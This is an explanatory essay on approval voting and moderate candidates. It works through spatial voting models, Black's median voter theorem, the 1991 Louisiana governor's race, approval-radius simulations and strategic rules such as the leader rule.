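# Approval voting and moderate candidates: when electing the middle serves voters and when it does not

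## What is approval voting, and who counts as a moderate?

Approval voting is a method for electing one person from several candidates. Each voter marks as many names as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Political scientists and mathematicians have studied it since the 1970s, and a recurring claim in their work is that it helps moderate candidates. Supporters usually cite this as a reason to adopt the method, while critics oppose it because they expect it to produce bland winners.

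Under plurality voting, each voter marks one candidate, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Under instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest first places is eliminated, and those ballots transfer to each voter's next choice. This repeats until one candidate remains. An approval ballot, by contrast, has no ranking, so a voter who marks two candidates helps both equally, even if they love one and barely accept the other. With three candidates, a voter has seven effectively different approval ballots, because marking nobody has the same effect as marking everybody. Under plurality voting there are four, including abstention.

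### Where the idea came from

Robert Weber proposed approval voting as a graduate student at Cornell, prompted by two elections in which, by his own account, he had supported losing candidates. He describes both in *Approval Voting*. In the 1970 race for a US Senate seat in New York, the Conservative James Buckley won with 39 percent because two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, split the rest. A year later, the Democratic nominee became mayor of Ithaca with 29.1 percent, two tenths of a point ahead of the Republican nominee, although three Republicans together took 60.7 percent. Weber reasoned that if voters could mark every candidate they approved of, similar candidates would stop taking votes from each other.

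The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn developed similar ideas independently, then published a joint analysis of approval voting in 1978. In *Approval Voting*, they compared the method with every other single-ballot system that doesn't use rankings and predicted that it would "help centrist candidates". They reasoned that a fringe candidate's supporters would mark their favourite and, for strategic reasons, probably a centrist too, so a new fringe candidate would take little support from centrists. They expected the same within parties, and doubted that George McGovern would have won the 1972 Democratic nomination under approval voting.

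Brams and Fishburn relied mostly on reconstructions from surveys. For the New York race they cited an estimate that Goodell, who finished last with 24 percent, would have won under approval voting with about 59 percent, against about 55 percent for each rival, because some of Buckley's and Ottinger's supporters would have marked him too. That lead depends on guesses about how people would have filled in a ballot they never saw. Brams and Fishburn predicted that centrists would win more often, but they also expected extremists to collect more votes. In one set of estimates for the 1968 presidential election, the third-party candidate George Wallace rises from 13.5 percent to 21.3.

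### Voters on a line

To be precise about "the middle", voting theorists place voters and candidates on a line, say from 1 on the far left to 9 on the far right. Voters prefer the nearer candidate. The farther the winner is from a voter, the lower that voter's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for them. The model leaves out honesty, competence, charm and any second issue that divides voters differently, all of which can matter a great deal in a real election.

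Here are three invented electorates of nineteen voters each. The numbered columns give how many voters stand at each position.

| Electorate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Median | Mean | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Two equal camps | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 and 8 |
| Two unequal camps | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.7 | 2 and 8 |

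The median voter has half of the other voters on each side. With nineteen voters, this is the tenth from either end. The mean is the average position. A peak, or mode, is a position where voters are more concentrated than at nearby positions.

In the one-peaked electorate, the most common position is 1, the median (the tenth voter's position) is 2, and the mean is 3 because a few voters far to the right raise it. If the voter at 8 moved to 9, the mean would rise slightly and the median would not change. In a symmetrical bell-shaped electorate all three coincide, which is probably why people talk about "the centre" as if it were one place.

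The other two electorates have two peaks, with a camp of voters around each. When the camps are equal in size, the median voter is at 5, between them, where there are few voters. When the camps are unequal, the median voter belongs to the bigger one. Someone at 5 is still between the camps, but thirteen of the nineteen voters are now to their left.

### The candidate who beats everyone one at a time

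In the 1780s two French theorists, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, disagreed about who should win an election with more than two candidates. Borda wanted to award points according to each voter's ranking. Condorcet thought the winner should be the candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. Voting theorists now call such a candidate the Condorcet winner. Richard Nixon was probably one in 1968. In the estimates that Brams and Fishburn cite, he beats Hubert Humphrey by 53.4 percent to 46.6 and Wallace by 81.5 to 18.5. The disagreement has never been settled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives good arguments for both Borda's choice and Condorcet's.

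A Condorcet winner need not exist, but when voters and candidates lie on a line, one always does, ties aside. The candidate nearest the median voter beats every other candidate one on one. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948 for committees choosing between motions. As Vlek describes the result in *Duncan Black*, the committee adopts the median motion if every member's preferences have a single peak.

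To prove that the candidate nearest the median voter beats any rival head to head, suppose that candidate, Ann, stands slightly to the median voter's left. (The same argument works with left and right swapped if she stands to the right.) Against a rival further to the right, the median voter prefers Ann because she is nearer. The halfway point between the two candidates therefore lies to the right of the median voter, so everyone to the median voter's left prefers Ann too. Against a rival further to the left, the median voter and everyone to that voter's right prefer Ann. Either way, Ann wins the median voter and half of the remaining voters, which is a majority.

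The argument doesn't depend on how many peaks the electorate has. With candidates at 2, 5 and 8 and two equal camps of voters, the candidate at 5 wins both two-way contests by 11 votes to 8, even though hardly any voters are near 5. With the unequal camps, the candidate at 2 is nearest the median voter and beats the one at 5 by 12 to 7. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spatial Models for Two-Candidate Elections* states that the theorem applies "whatever the distribution of the electorate's attitudes".

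Black's median voter theorem assumes that each voter has single-peaked preferences, meaning that a voter has one favourite position and likes others less the further they are from it. An electorate can meet this condition even if it is split into five camps. People often mistake the condition for a claim about how voters are distributed. A commentator at the Hoover Institution, for example, bases the theorem's prediction on voter sentiment having a bell shape, with most voters in the middle. The mistake probably comes from the word "peak", which can describe either one voter's preferences or the distribution of voters. A teaching sheet from Claremont McKenna College keeps the two ideas apart by drawing each person's utility curve first, and only then sorting the voters by where their curves peak.

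The condition on individuals matters, because a single voter who likes the middle option least can leave an election without a Condorcet winner. For example, three voters might be choosing among left, middle and right. The first ranks them left, middle, right. The second ranks them middle, right, left. The third ranks them right, left, middle. Left then beats middle, middle beats right, and right beats left, each by two votes to one, so no option beats both of the others.

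The other real restriction is that candidates must differ in only one dimension. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) points out that Black's conclusion does not extend to more dimensions. It shows a weaker result that holds under certain conditions. If defeating the mean voter's favourite outcome takes a 64 percent majority, no alternative can do it.

### Three things "moderate" can mean

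One definition of a moderate is a candidate near the median voter. By Black's theorem, such a candidate wins two-way contests, wherever on the line they stand. In the unequal electorate above, the moderate by this definition is a candidate at 2 or 3, whom the smaller camp would hardly call moderate.

A moderate can also be a middle candidate, meaning one who stands between two camps. This is the same candidate as the one near the median only if the camps are equal in size. If one camp is larger, the middle candidate loses to that camp's own candidate.

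A moderate can also be someone whom many voters find acceptable. This is the quality that approval ballots measure most directly, and a candidate's position on the line only partly determines it. Voters on both sides may reject a middle candidate if they accept only candidates close to their own position, and many voters may accept a candidate far to one side because they think that candidate is honest.

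People who argue about approval voting shift between these meanings. The claim that it elects moderates can be about majorities, geography or popularity, and evidence for one version is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### The centre squeeze

Reformers worry about the middle because plurality voting and similar methods can disadvantage centrist candidates. In the earlier example of two equal camps with candidates at 2, 5 and 8, the candidate at 5 would beat either rival one on one, but is the first choice of only three voters, while each rival is the first choice of eight. Plurality voting puts this candidate last, and instant-runoff voting eliminates them first. The defeat of a centrist who would win every two-way contest but has too few first choices is called the centre squeeze.

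The favourite real example is the 1991 election for governor of Louisiana. The state put candidates of all parties on one ballot and, if nobody won a majority, sent the top two to a runoff. The incumbent, Buddy Roemer, had won office as a Democrat and switched to the Republicans that March. To his left was Edwin Edwards, a Democrat who had served three terms as governor and been acquitted of federal racketeering charges, and to his right was David Duke, a Republican state legislator and former grand wizard of the Ku Klux Klan. Mark McKinnon, who had helped run Roemer's previous campaign, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Gumbo Politics* (1991) that the governor now had "a bomb thrower on the right and a flame thrower on the left".

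Edwards took 33.8 percent in the first round, Duke 31.7 and Roemer 26.5, so Roemer was eliminated. Before that vote, a reporter had asked Edwards which rival he would prefer in a runoff, and he replied that Duke "would be easier", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Klan Leader in Louisiana Runoff* (1991). Edwards beat Duke in the runoff by 61 percent to 39.

Roemer was probably the Condorcet winner, meaning he would have beaten both Edwards and Duke one on one, but the race against Edwards could have been close. Aaron Hamlin, whose nonprofit campaigns for approval voting, called him the Condorcet winner in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Politics is so much worse because we use an atrocious 18th century voting system*, introduce him as a man who would "easily" have beaten either opponent. Smith, also an advocate, collected the polls in *Louisiana's famous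 1991 "Lizard versus Wizard" Governor race*. In a September 1991 poll, Roemer led Edwards by only 46.0 percent to 42.7, with the rest undecided. The evidence that he would have beaten Duke is stronger. A poll reported days before the first round had Roemer winning that runoff, and Edwards's supporters, many of them Black, were very unlikely to vote for a Klansman.

These accounts mostly blame the runoff system. FairVote's *Louisiana's Nonpartisian Primary* (2000) argues that in a crowded field a top-two first round favours candidates with strong but narrow core support, and recommends instant-runoff voting as one remedy. Instant-runoff voting would very likely still have eliminated Roemer. He trailed Duke by 80,652 votes, and the nine minor candidates had 124,127 between them. Even if all of those ballots had transferred to Roemer or Duke, Roemer would have needed more than four in five of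 them to overtake Duke.

Smith thinks Roemer would have won easily under approval voting, citing polls in which 58 percent of Louisianans approved of Roemer and, on average, 34 percent approved of Edwards. It is believable that Roemer would have led Edwards, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The polls measured job performance or general favourability, at different times and with different wording, and someone who tells a pollster that the governor is doing all right may not mark his name on a ballot next to their favourite's. In a poll where people rated their feelings towards the three men from 0 to 100, Roemer scored 30, Edwards 28 and Duke 24, though Smith is not sure exactly what those figures represent.

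Louisiana is an easy case to judge because one of the alternatives was David Duke. Judging is harder when the two camps are large, their candidates are respectable, and almost nobody's first choice is the candidate in the middle. Approval voting may well elect that candidate. When it does, are the voters better off, or has the method rewarded the candidate for taking a position between the other two?

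## Why do broadly acceptable candidates gain under approval voting?

Suppose 45 percent of voters favour a left-wing candidate, L, 45 percent favour a right-wing candidate, R, and 10 percent favour a centrist, M. Under plurality voting, L and R get 45 percent each and M comes last with 10 percent, although M would beat either rival by 55 to 45 in a two-way contest.

Now suppose the same people use approval ballots and vote sincerely, marking the candidates they find acceptable without regard to who is likely to win. Everyone marks their own group's candidate. Centre voters mark nobody else, but a share q of each camp also marks M. L and R still have 45 percent each, and M has 10 + 90q percent. M overtakes them once 90q is more than 35, or q is above about 39 percent. If 40 percent of each camp marks M, M wins with 46 percent to 45 percent each for L and R, even though 60 percent of each camp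 do not mark M.

Ford's *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2018) describes the centrists who gain from approval voting as candidates who may have weak support from a majority. In the example, M doesn't even need a majority to win.

### Why the extra marks go to the middle

L could also collect extra marks, but M gains more from them when voters cast sincere ballots. *Multiple Votes, Multiple Candidacies and Polarization* (Dellis and Oak, 2013) uses a standard definition of a sincere ballot, under which a voter who marks one candidate also marks every candidate they like better. Right-wing voters rank the candidates R, M, L, so any of them who marks L must also mark M, and the ballot does not put L ahead of M. The same is true of a centre voter who marks L. The only ballots that put L ahead of M come from left-wing voters who mark only L. A right-wing voter who marks two names, however,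 marks R and M, which gives M a vote that L does not get.

Dellis and Oak illustrate this with an example in which every voter casts exactly two votes. M is the second choice of both camps, so every ballot includes M, and L and R split the remaining votes. They point out that the example assumes a fixed list of candidates and sincere voters.

The 39 percent threshold depends on how voters mark their ballots and on the size of each camp. If each centre voter also marks L or R, in equal numbers, L and R rise to 50 percent and M needs approval from 44 percent of each camp. If no right-wing voters mark M, M needs approval from 78 percent of the left-wing camp. If the camps are 54 and 36 percent of the electorate instead of 45 each, M needs approval from 49 percent of both, because the larger camp's candidate starts further ahead.

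None of this determines q. A left-wing voter who marks only L is voting sincerely, and so is one who marks L and M. Laslier (2010) points out in *In Silico Voting Experiments* that sincerity determines a voter's ballot under plurality voting but not under approval voting. Ford reports the same problem as a criticism of approval voting, since the ballot gives voters no obvious principle for deciding which candidates are good enough to approve. To predict who wins, a model needs an extra assumption about how voters make that decision.

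### The approval radius

The simplest assumption is that voters approve every candidate within a certain distance r, the approval radius, of their own position. The political scientists James Enelow and Melvin Hinich were discussing such models in the 1980s, according to *How to Sample Approval Elections?* (2022). Using a single radius for all voters is the more popular way to generate approval ballots in simulations on a map of opinion. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) counts twelve papers that do this.

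If a voter approves everyone within r of the voter, then a candidate gets the approval of everyone within r of the candidate. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information*, make the same switch. It turns the election into a question about windows. Put a window of width 2r over the line, centred on the candidate, and count the voters inside it. If F(x) is the share of voters at or to the left of position x, a candidate at x gets

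F(x + r) − F(x − r).

To find the best place to stand, slide the window slightly to the right. It picks up some voters at its right edge and loses some at its left edge. If voters are denser at the right edge, the move is worth making. At the best position, neither direction helps, so the two edges must be equally dense:

f(x + r) = f(x − r),

where f is the density of voters. The worst position between two camps can satisfy this equation as well, so it is necessary to check that moving the window away in either direction actually loses voters.

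Whether a small shift in position gains a candidate approvals depends on the density of voters at the edges of the window, not at the candidate's own position x. When the radius r is very small, this distinction matters little because the edges are so close to the candidate. The window then holds roughly 2r × f(x) of the electorate, where f is the density of voters, so the candidate standing where density is highest wins. With a larger radius, a candidate in a sparsely populated stretch can still have crowds inside the window on both sides.

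### One peak

If voters form a single normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), the centre is the best position at every approval radius. With a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of voters are within 1 of the centre. At a radius of 0.5, 38 percent of voters approve of a candidate at the centre and 24 percent approve of one standing 1 away. The figures are 68 and 48 percent at a radius of 1, and 95 and 84 percent at a radius of 2.

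In *Approval with Runoff*, Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022) found the same with a triangular distribution, where the density falls linearly from the centre. They gave all voters the same approval radius and used approval ballots to choose two finalists for a runoff. Under the rules they plotted, the first finalist is always the ordinary approval winner, and that candidate is at the centre for every radius shown.

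A single peak isn't enough if the electorate is lopsided, like the nineteen voters described earlier. If there is a candidate at every position and voters approve only candidates at their own position, the candidate at 1 wins with 6 approvals. With a radius of 1, the candidate at 2 wins with 13. With a radius of 2, the candidate at 3 wins with 16, and with a radius of 3, the candidate at 4 wins with 18. As the radius grows, the winner moves from the peak (1) to the median (2), then to the mean (3), and then beyond all of them.

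This happens because, as the radius grows, every candidate becomes acceptable to the crowd of voters near 1, so the candidates compete for the few voters on the far right. At the extreme, the best position is the midpoint between the most left-wing and most right-wing voters, since a candidate there is the first to be acceptable to everybody. That midpoint may have no particular connection with the median voter.

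### Two equal camps

Now suppose that half the voters are normally distributed around −3 and the other half around +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups barely overlap. One candidate stands at each peak, and a middle candidate stands at 0, where there are hardly any voters.

| Approval radius | Candidate at 0 | Each candidate at a peak | Average marks per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
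| 1 | 2% | 34% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 16% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 84% | 51% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 75% | 2.5 |

The middle candidate has no chance when voters approve anyone within a radius of 2, and can't be beaten when the radius is 4. The switch comes at 3, half the distance between the peaks, where a voter at either peak is just willing to approve a candidate at 0. Half of each camp is closer to the middle than its peak, so the candidate at 0 gets approval from half of all voters. A candidate at a peak gets nearly all of one camp and almost none of the other, which is also about half of all voters.

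At a radius of 3, a candidate's position between the peaks makes almost no difference. A candidate at 1.5 gets 93 percent of the right-hand camp and 7 percent of the left-hand one, which is also half of all voters. Moving towards one camp gains as many voters there as it loses in the other. At a smaller radius, a candidate who moves from the middle towards a peak gains more voters than they lose, and at a larger radius they lose more than they gain.

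To benefit from approval voting, a candidate in the middle of a divided electorate needs about half of each camp to find them acceptable. This is a stricter condition than the usual talk of approval voting electing moderates suggests. If people approve only of candidates fairly close to themselves, the middle candidate finishes last by a wide margin, just as under plurality voting.

The last column gives a rough way to tell whether the middle candidate will win. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments* suggests choosing the radius so that voters approve a given number of candidates on average. In this electorate, with these three candidates, the middle candidate starts to win when voters approve about one and a half candidates on average. That threshold would be different with a different field.

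With more than two camps, the winner can change back and forth as voters become more tolerant. Suppose there are four equal, tightly packed camps at −6, −2, 2 and 6, and two candidates at 0 and 2. At an approval radius of 3, the candidate at 0 wins the approval of the two inner camps, while the candidate at 2 gets only one camp. At a radius of 5, the candidate at 0 still has two camps, but the candidate at 2 has three and wins. At a radius of 7, the candidate at 0 has all four and wins again. Greater tolerance therefore doesn't always help the candidate in the centre, although enough of it eventually does.

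### When one camp is larger

When the two camps are equal in size, the middle candidate is also at the median, so it is hard to tell whether approval voting favors a central position or a majority position. Making the camps unequal separates the two. If 60 percent of voters are in the left-hand camp and 40 percent in the right-hand one, with everything else unchanged, the median voter is at about −2, inside the larger camp. By Black's theorem, a candidate there beats any rival one on one.

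| Approval radius | Candidate at −3 | Candidate at −2 (median) | Candidate at 0 | Candidate at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3% | 50.5% | 15.9% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 59.9% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 84.1% | 41.4% |

At a radius of 4, the candidate at 0 wins easily, with 84 percent to 66 percent for the candidate at −2. But if those two were the only candidates and everyone voted for the nearer one, the candidate at −2 would win by 59 to 41, because nearly all of the larger camp is to the left of −1, the halfway point between them.

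The median candidate does badly at all three radii. When the radius is small, the candidate at the peak of the larger camp has more voters nearby, and when it is large, the candidate at 0 gets approvals from most voters in both camps. The candidate at −2 has the most approvals only when the radius is between about 3.1 and 3.3.

The middle candidate's total does not depend on the sizes of the camps. A candidate at 0 is equally far from both peaks, so the same proportion of each camp approves them. At a radius of 4, that is 84 percent whether the camps split 50 to 50 or 80 to 20. The other candidates' totals do change, and at 80 to 20 the candidate at −2 rises to 83 percent, just below the middle candidate.

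With 60 to 40 camps and an approval radius of 4, the best position is about −0.2. The larger camp pulls it slightly to the left, but it stays far from the median. A voter's favourite gets the same single approval as any other candidate that voter approves, and at this radius nearly everyone in the larger camp approves the candidate at −2. A candidate who moves from −2 towards 0 loses some voters at the far left but gains many more from the right.

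Sincere approval voting can therefore elect a candidate whom more people accept over one whom the majority prefers. Whether that is good for the voters depends on how much the majority loses by it. The result also depends on the 60 percent continuing to approve the candidate at 0 even though they could elect someone closer to them, and voters who know the polls might not do so.

### Other ways of drawing the line

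Published models differ on whether middle candidates win when voters are divided, and much of the difference comes from how they define an acceptable candidate. Mukherjee (2026), in *Electoral Systems Simulator*, simulated a polarised electorate of 5,000 sincere voters, with 55 percent clustered around one point on an economic and a social scale and 45 percent around another. Of the five candidates, one stood between the camps, but approval voting elected a candidate from the larger camp, as did plurality voting, a two-round runoff and instant-runoff voting. In 200 further trials, each with a new sample of 2,000 voters, the ranking of the voting systems stayed the same.

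Mukherjee's voters approve any candidate whose distance from them is at most a certain multiple of the distance to their favourite, rather than any candidate within a fixed radius. This makes voters very choosy if a candidate stands close to them, which is true of most voters in a polarised electorate with a candidate at each peak.

The two equal camps at −3 and +3 show how much the cut-off matters. If voters approve anyone up to twice as far away as their favourite, a voter at −2.5, who is 0.5 from the candidate at −3, has a limit of 1. The candidate at 0 is 2.5 away. Only voters between −2 and +2, and a handful at the far edges, approve the middle candidate, who gets 16 percent, while the candidates at the peaks get 49 percent each. Raising the multiple to three brings the middle candidate up to only 29 percent. The middle candidate's bad result in Mukherjee's simulation is therefore probably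 due as much to the cut-off as to the polarisation.

By contrast, Weber describes a rule in which voters who know nothing about how others will vote do best by approving every candidate they rate above the average of the field. This cutoff depends on who else is running, so a bad candidate can lower the average enough for a voter to approve a mediocre one.

The same electorate, following the same rule, can produce a near tie or a landslide depending on how voters' utility falls with distance. Take candidates at −3, 0 and 3 again. The middle candidate is above average for a voter if the voter's utility for that candidate is higher than their average utility for the other two. Suppose that utility falls with the square of distance, so each further step away lowers it more than the last. For a voter at v, the middle candidate is worth −v², and the other two average −v² − 9. The middle candidate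 is then above average for every voter and gets 100 percent. If utility instead falls in proportion to distance, the middle candidate is above average only for voters between −3 and 3, and exactly average for those further out. The middle candidate then gets 50 percent and each rival 49.

Voters may also mark a fixed number of names. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) includes simulations of a rule where everyone marks half of the field. Candidates near the centre do well in them because they tend to be in the top half of most people's rankings. This works when voters and candidates are spread around a common centre. It would fail if two camps each had three candidates and a seventh stood in the middle. Voters marking three names would use all their marks within their own camp, leaving the middle candidate with only the votes of any centre voters.

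Delemazure and colleagues say there is little research on which assumption is closest to what people do. They gave every voter the same radius because it is simple and leaves one number to vary, and they do not argue that real voters share one. They report that a 2018 study by Van der Straeten and colleagues found that, of the rules that give each voter a threshold, the above-average rule matched actual behaviour least well. The assumption that voters mark a fixed number of names worked well if that number was close to the number of seats being filled, which is of limited help in an election for one office.

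In Laslier's simulations, approval voters respond strategically to an announced ranking of the candidates, as they might to a poll, rather than voting sincerely. His results for plurality voting are still a useful comparison. He placed eleven voters and a number of candidates at random along a line, with every position equally likely. Sincere plurality voting elected the candidate nearest the median 74 percent of the time with three candidates, 53 percent with five and 31 percent with fifteen.

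When voters are spread evenly along a line, approval voting also may not favour the most central candidate. If the line runs from 0 to 1 and voters approve every candidate within 0.2 of their own position, every candidate between 0.2 and 0.8 gets 40 percent approval, because a candidate who moves within that range gains as many voters as they lose. Candidates nearer the ends get less. A larger approval radius narrows the range of tied candidates.

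### When voters have different radii

Some voters are easier to please than others. The simplest way to model this is to give each voter a random radius and have them approve every candidate within it. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) simulates this on a line from 0 to 1, with radii drawn so that about two-thirds of voters approve only candidates within 0.15 of them.

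If a voter's radius doesn't depend on their position, a candidate's total is the average of the totals they would get at each radius. With one normal peak, the centre wins at every radius, so it also wins with any mixture of radii. With two equal camps, the result depends on the mixture. If half of the voters in each camp have a radius of 2 and half a radius of 4, the middle candidate gets 50.0 percent and the candidates at the peaks get 49.4, almost the same result as if everyone had a radius of 3.

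The same arithmetic applies when approval is a matter of chance. If a voter's probability of marking a candidate falls gradually with distance, the totals are the same as if voters had sharp limits of different sizes. In *Spatial Approval Voting*, Laslier (2005) uses a probabilistic model of this general kind to infer candidates' relative positions from approval ballots, with a statistical method that looks for the main patterns in which candidates are marked together. He applied it to ballots from an experiment at the 2002 French presidential election.

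*Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* also describes a model in which each candidate has their own reach, and every voter within that distance approves them. Reach is a reasonable stand-in for honesty or competence. In the two-camp electorate, a candidate at 3 with a reach of 6 gets 75 percent approval and beats a middle candidate with a reach of 3.5, who gets 69 percent.

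Voters also do not always approve candidates in one unbroken stretch, as any approval radius implies. In *Ce que le vote par approbation révèle des préférences des électeurs français*, Lebon, Baujard and colleagues used experimental approval ballots from the 2012 French presidential election to place the candidates on an axis, and got something close to the usual left-right order. But voters often approved candidates on both sides while leaving out those in between. Such ballots do not help the middle candidates they omit, however many other names are marked.

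Unequal radii also weaken the guarantees that theorists can give. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2019) compares the approval winner with the candidate who has the smallest total distance to the voters. If all radii are equal, and between a quarter and half of the voters approve that closest candidate, then the winner's total distance is at most three times the smallest possible. Outside that range the limit is higher. It is nine times if only a tenth of voters approve the closest candidate, and eleven times if nine-tenths do, since almost every candidate may then be acceptable to almost every voter. These are worst cases, and ordinary electorates would usually do much better. If radii can differ without restriction, there is no limit on how much larger the winner's total distance can be.

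When one camp is more tolerant than the other, the best position for a candidate can shift from the middle towards the choosier camp. Suppose again that there are two equal camps around −3 and +3, but that left-wing voters have a radius of 3 and right-wing voters a radius of 5. A candidate at 0 gets 74 percent approval, while a candidate at 1, slightly on the tolerant camp's side, gets only 58 percent. The best position is −1, where a candidate gets 84 percent. Its distance from the middle is half the difference between the two radii.

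Right-wing voters would mostly approve a candidate at 0 or 1, but they also approve one at −1. A candidate therefore gains nothing by standing closer to them, but must appeal to left-wing voters to win their approval. As a result, under sincere approval voting, the side that is easier to please gets a winner further from its own views. A right-wing voter who notices this has good reason to approve fewer candidates than they find acceptable.

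## What happens when voters are strategic?

A voter who decides to approve fewer candidates than they find acceptable still has to choose where to stop. The usual advice is to approve every candidate who would be better than the result the voter expects. Ossipoff (2012), in *Why Approval Soon Homes In on the Voter Median*, calls this the better-than-expectation strategy. An approval only matters if it makes that candidate win in place of someone else, so it is worth giving when the candidate is better than what the voter would probably get otherwise.

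Weber gives a more exact rule. For each of a candidate's rivals, the voter multiplies the chance of a close race between the two by how much more the voter likes the candidate than the rival. The voter should approve the candidate if these products add up to a positive number.

Suppose a voter rates three candidates 10, 5 and 0. From polls, the voter expects that a close race, if there is one, will be between the first and second with probability 0.7, the first and third with 0.2, and the second and third with 0.1. The sum for the second candidate is 0.7 × (5 − 10) + 0.1 × (5 − 0) = −3, so the voter marks only the first. If the 0.7 and the 0.1 are swapped, the sum is +3 and the voter marks both the first and the second. The voter's ratings are the same in both cases, and both ballots are sincere by the definition that Dellis and Oak use.

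Brams and Fishburn proved in 1978 that, whatever the polls show, voters never gain by leaving out their favourite or marking the candidate they like least. With three candidates on a line, voters in each camp therefore only have to decide whether to mark the candidate in the middle.

### The leader rule

*Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) models elections in which every mark has a tiny chance of going unrecorded. Even an election that looks settled could therefore end in a tie, where one more ballot could decide it. Some of these improbable ties are vastly less likely than others, so for each candidate a voter needs to consider only the likeliest tie involving that candidate. For the expected leader, this is a tie with the main challenger, and for every other candidate it is a tie with the leader.

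The best ballot then follows the rule that gave the published version of the paper its title, *The Leader Rule* (2009). The voter approves every candidate they prefer to the expected leader, approves the leader only if they prefer the leader to the main challenger, and approves no one else.

This is the usual advice for a voter who is nearly certain who will win, because the result they expect is then a win for the leader. The voter only has to rank the candidates and guess the top two, without assigning utilities.

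If everyone votes this way, the leader's total is the share of voters who prefer the leader to the challenger. Any other candidate's total is the share who prefer that candidate to the leader. A Condorcet winner who is expected to lead therefore gets more than half of the votes and every other candidate gets less than half, so the expected leader wins.

A leader can last only if they would beat every rival one on one. Each voter approves either the leader or the challenger, but not both, so if the leader finishes first, fewer than half of voters approve the challenger, and fewer still approve any other rival. Each rival's total is also the share of voters who prefer that rival to the leader, so the leader would beat them all. When voters and candidates are placed on a line, the winner is the candidate nearest the median voter.

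This can change a lot in the electorate with 60 percent of voters around −3 and 40 percent around +3, where the candidates stand at −2, 0 and 3. Suppose voters answer a first poll sincerely, with an approval radius of 4, and then switch to the leader rule.

| What voters expect | Candidate at −2 | Candidate at 0 | Candidate at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sincere approval, radius 4) | 66% | 84% | 41% |
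| 0 leads, −2 challenges | 59% | 41% | 37% |
| −2 leads, 0 challenges | 59% | 41% | 40% |
| 0 leads, 3 challenges | 59% | 63% | 37% |

After the first poll, voters expect 0 to lead and −2 to be the main challenger. Nearly everyone in the larger camp prefers −2 to 0, so they stop approving 0, whose approval falls from 84 percent to 41 percent. This puts −2 ahead in the next poll. When voters adjust again, almost nothing changes, so −2 stays ahead. If voters had instead expected 3 to be the main challenger, 0 would still have led the second poll, with 63 percent to 59 percent for −2, but −2 would have overtaken 0 in the third.

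Strategic voting can also help a middle candidate. With equal camps at −3 and +3 and an approval radius of 2, only 16 percent of sincere voters approve the candidate at 0. Under the leader rule, 53 percent do, because whichever camp is behind approves that candidate to stop the other side. Voters' tolerance, which determined the outcome under sincere voting, no longer matters, and the middle candidate wins exactly when they are the candidate nearest the median.

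On a line, voters who follow the rule always reach that candidate, and Ossipoff explains why. If the expected winner is to the right of the median voter, a candidate just to the winner's left gets approval from every voter closer to that candidate than to the winner, and those voters are a majority. Candidates further left get less approval, because the halfway point between them and the winner is further left. The lead therefore moves towards the median, one candidate at a time. Ossipoff pictures this happening over a series of elections and expects it to speed up as voters anticipate the shift. Regular polls could produce the same shift within one campaign.

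If voters and candidates don't fit on a line, the process can miss a Condorcet winner. *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*, a 2026 blog post by an advocate of approval voting, includes an example from Rob LeGrand. Of 100 voters, narrow majorities prefer B to each of A, C and D, so B is the Condorcet winner. But 66 prefer C to A, 61 prefer D to C, and 73 prefer A to D. If A is expected to lead, C gets 66 approvals and takes the lead. D then overtakes C with 61, and A overtakes D with 73. B comes second each time, with approvals from more than half the voters.

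Where there is no Condorcet winner, Laslier shows that some rival will overtake any clear leader whom voters expect.

### When neither side is clearly ahead

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters share beliefs about which pairs of candidates might end up in a close race, each voter casts the best ballot given those beliefs, and the vote totals are consistent with those beliefs. One electorate can have several equilibria.

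In Myerson and Weber's example, 60 percent of voters favour two similar candidates. Half of these voters rate one of the pair 10 and the other 9, and the other half do the reverse. All of them rate a third candidate 0. The remaining 40 percent rate the third candidate 10 and the other two 0. Plurality voting has an equilibrium in which everyone votes for their favourite and the third candidate wins with 40 percent.

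Approval voting has no equilibrium in which the third candidate is the only likely winner. It has two in which one of the majority's two similar candidates wins with 60 percent, the third candidate gets 40 percent, and the other similar candidate gets 30 percent. It has one more in which a third of the majority marks both of its candidates, and all three candidates tie at 40 percent. The tie arises because each half of the majority wants the other half to mark both candidates.

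The same theory allows a centrist to fail. Take the earlier electorate with 45 percent for L, 45 percent for R and 10 percent for the centrist M. Set a camp voter's utility at 1 if their own side wins and 0 if the other side does, and call the value of M to them m. For a left-wing voter, marking M is worthwhile if

(chance of a close M–R race) × m > (chance of a close M–L race) × (1 − m).

Suppose everyone expects L and R to finish level at the top, so that M is equally likely to end up in a close race with either. Because these chances are equal, the voter marks M only if m is more than one half. If everyone in both camps values M at less than that, none of them marks M, who stays at 10 percent. L and R then finish level at the top, as expected, so this expectation is as stable as the one that would have elected M.

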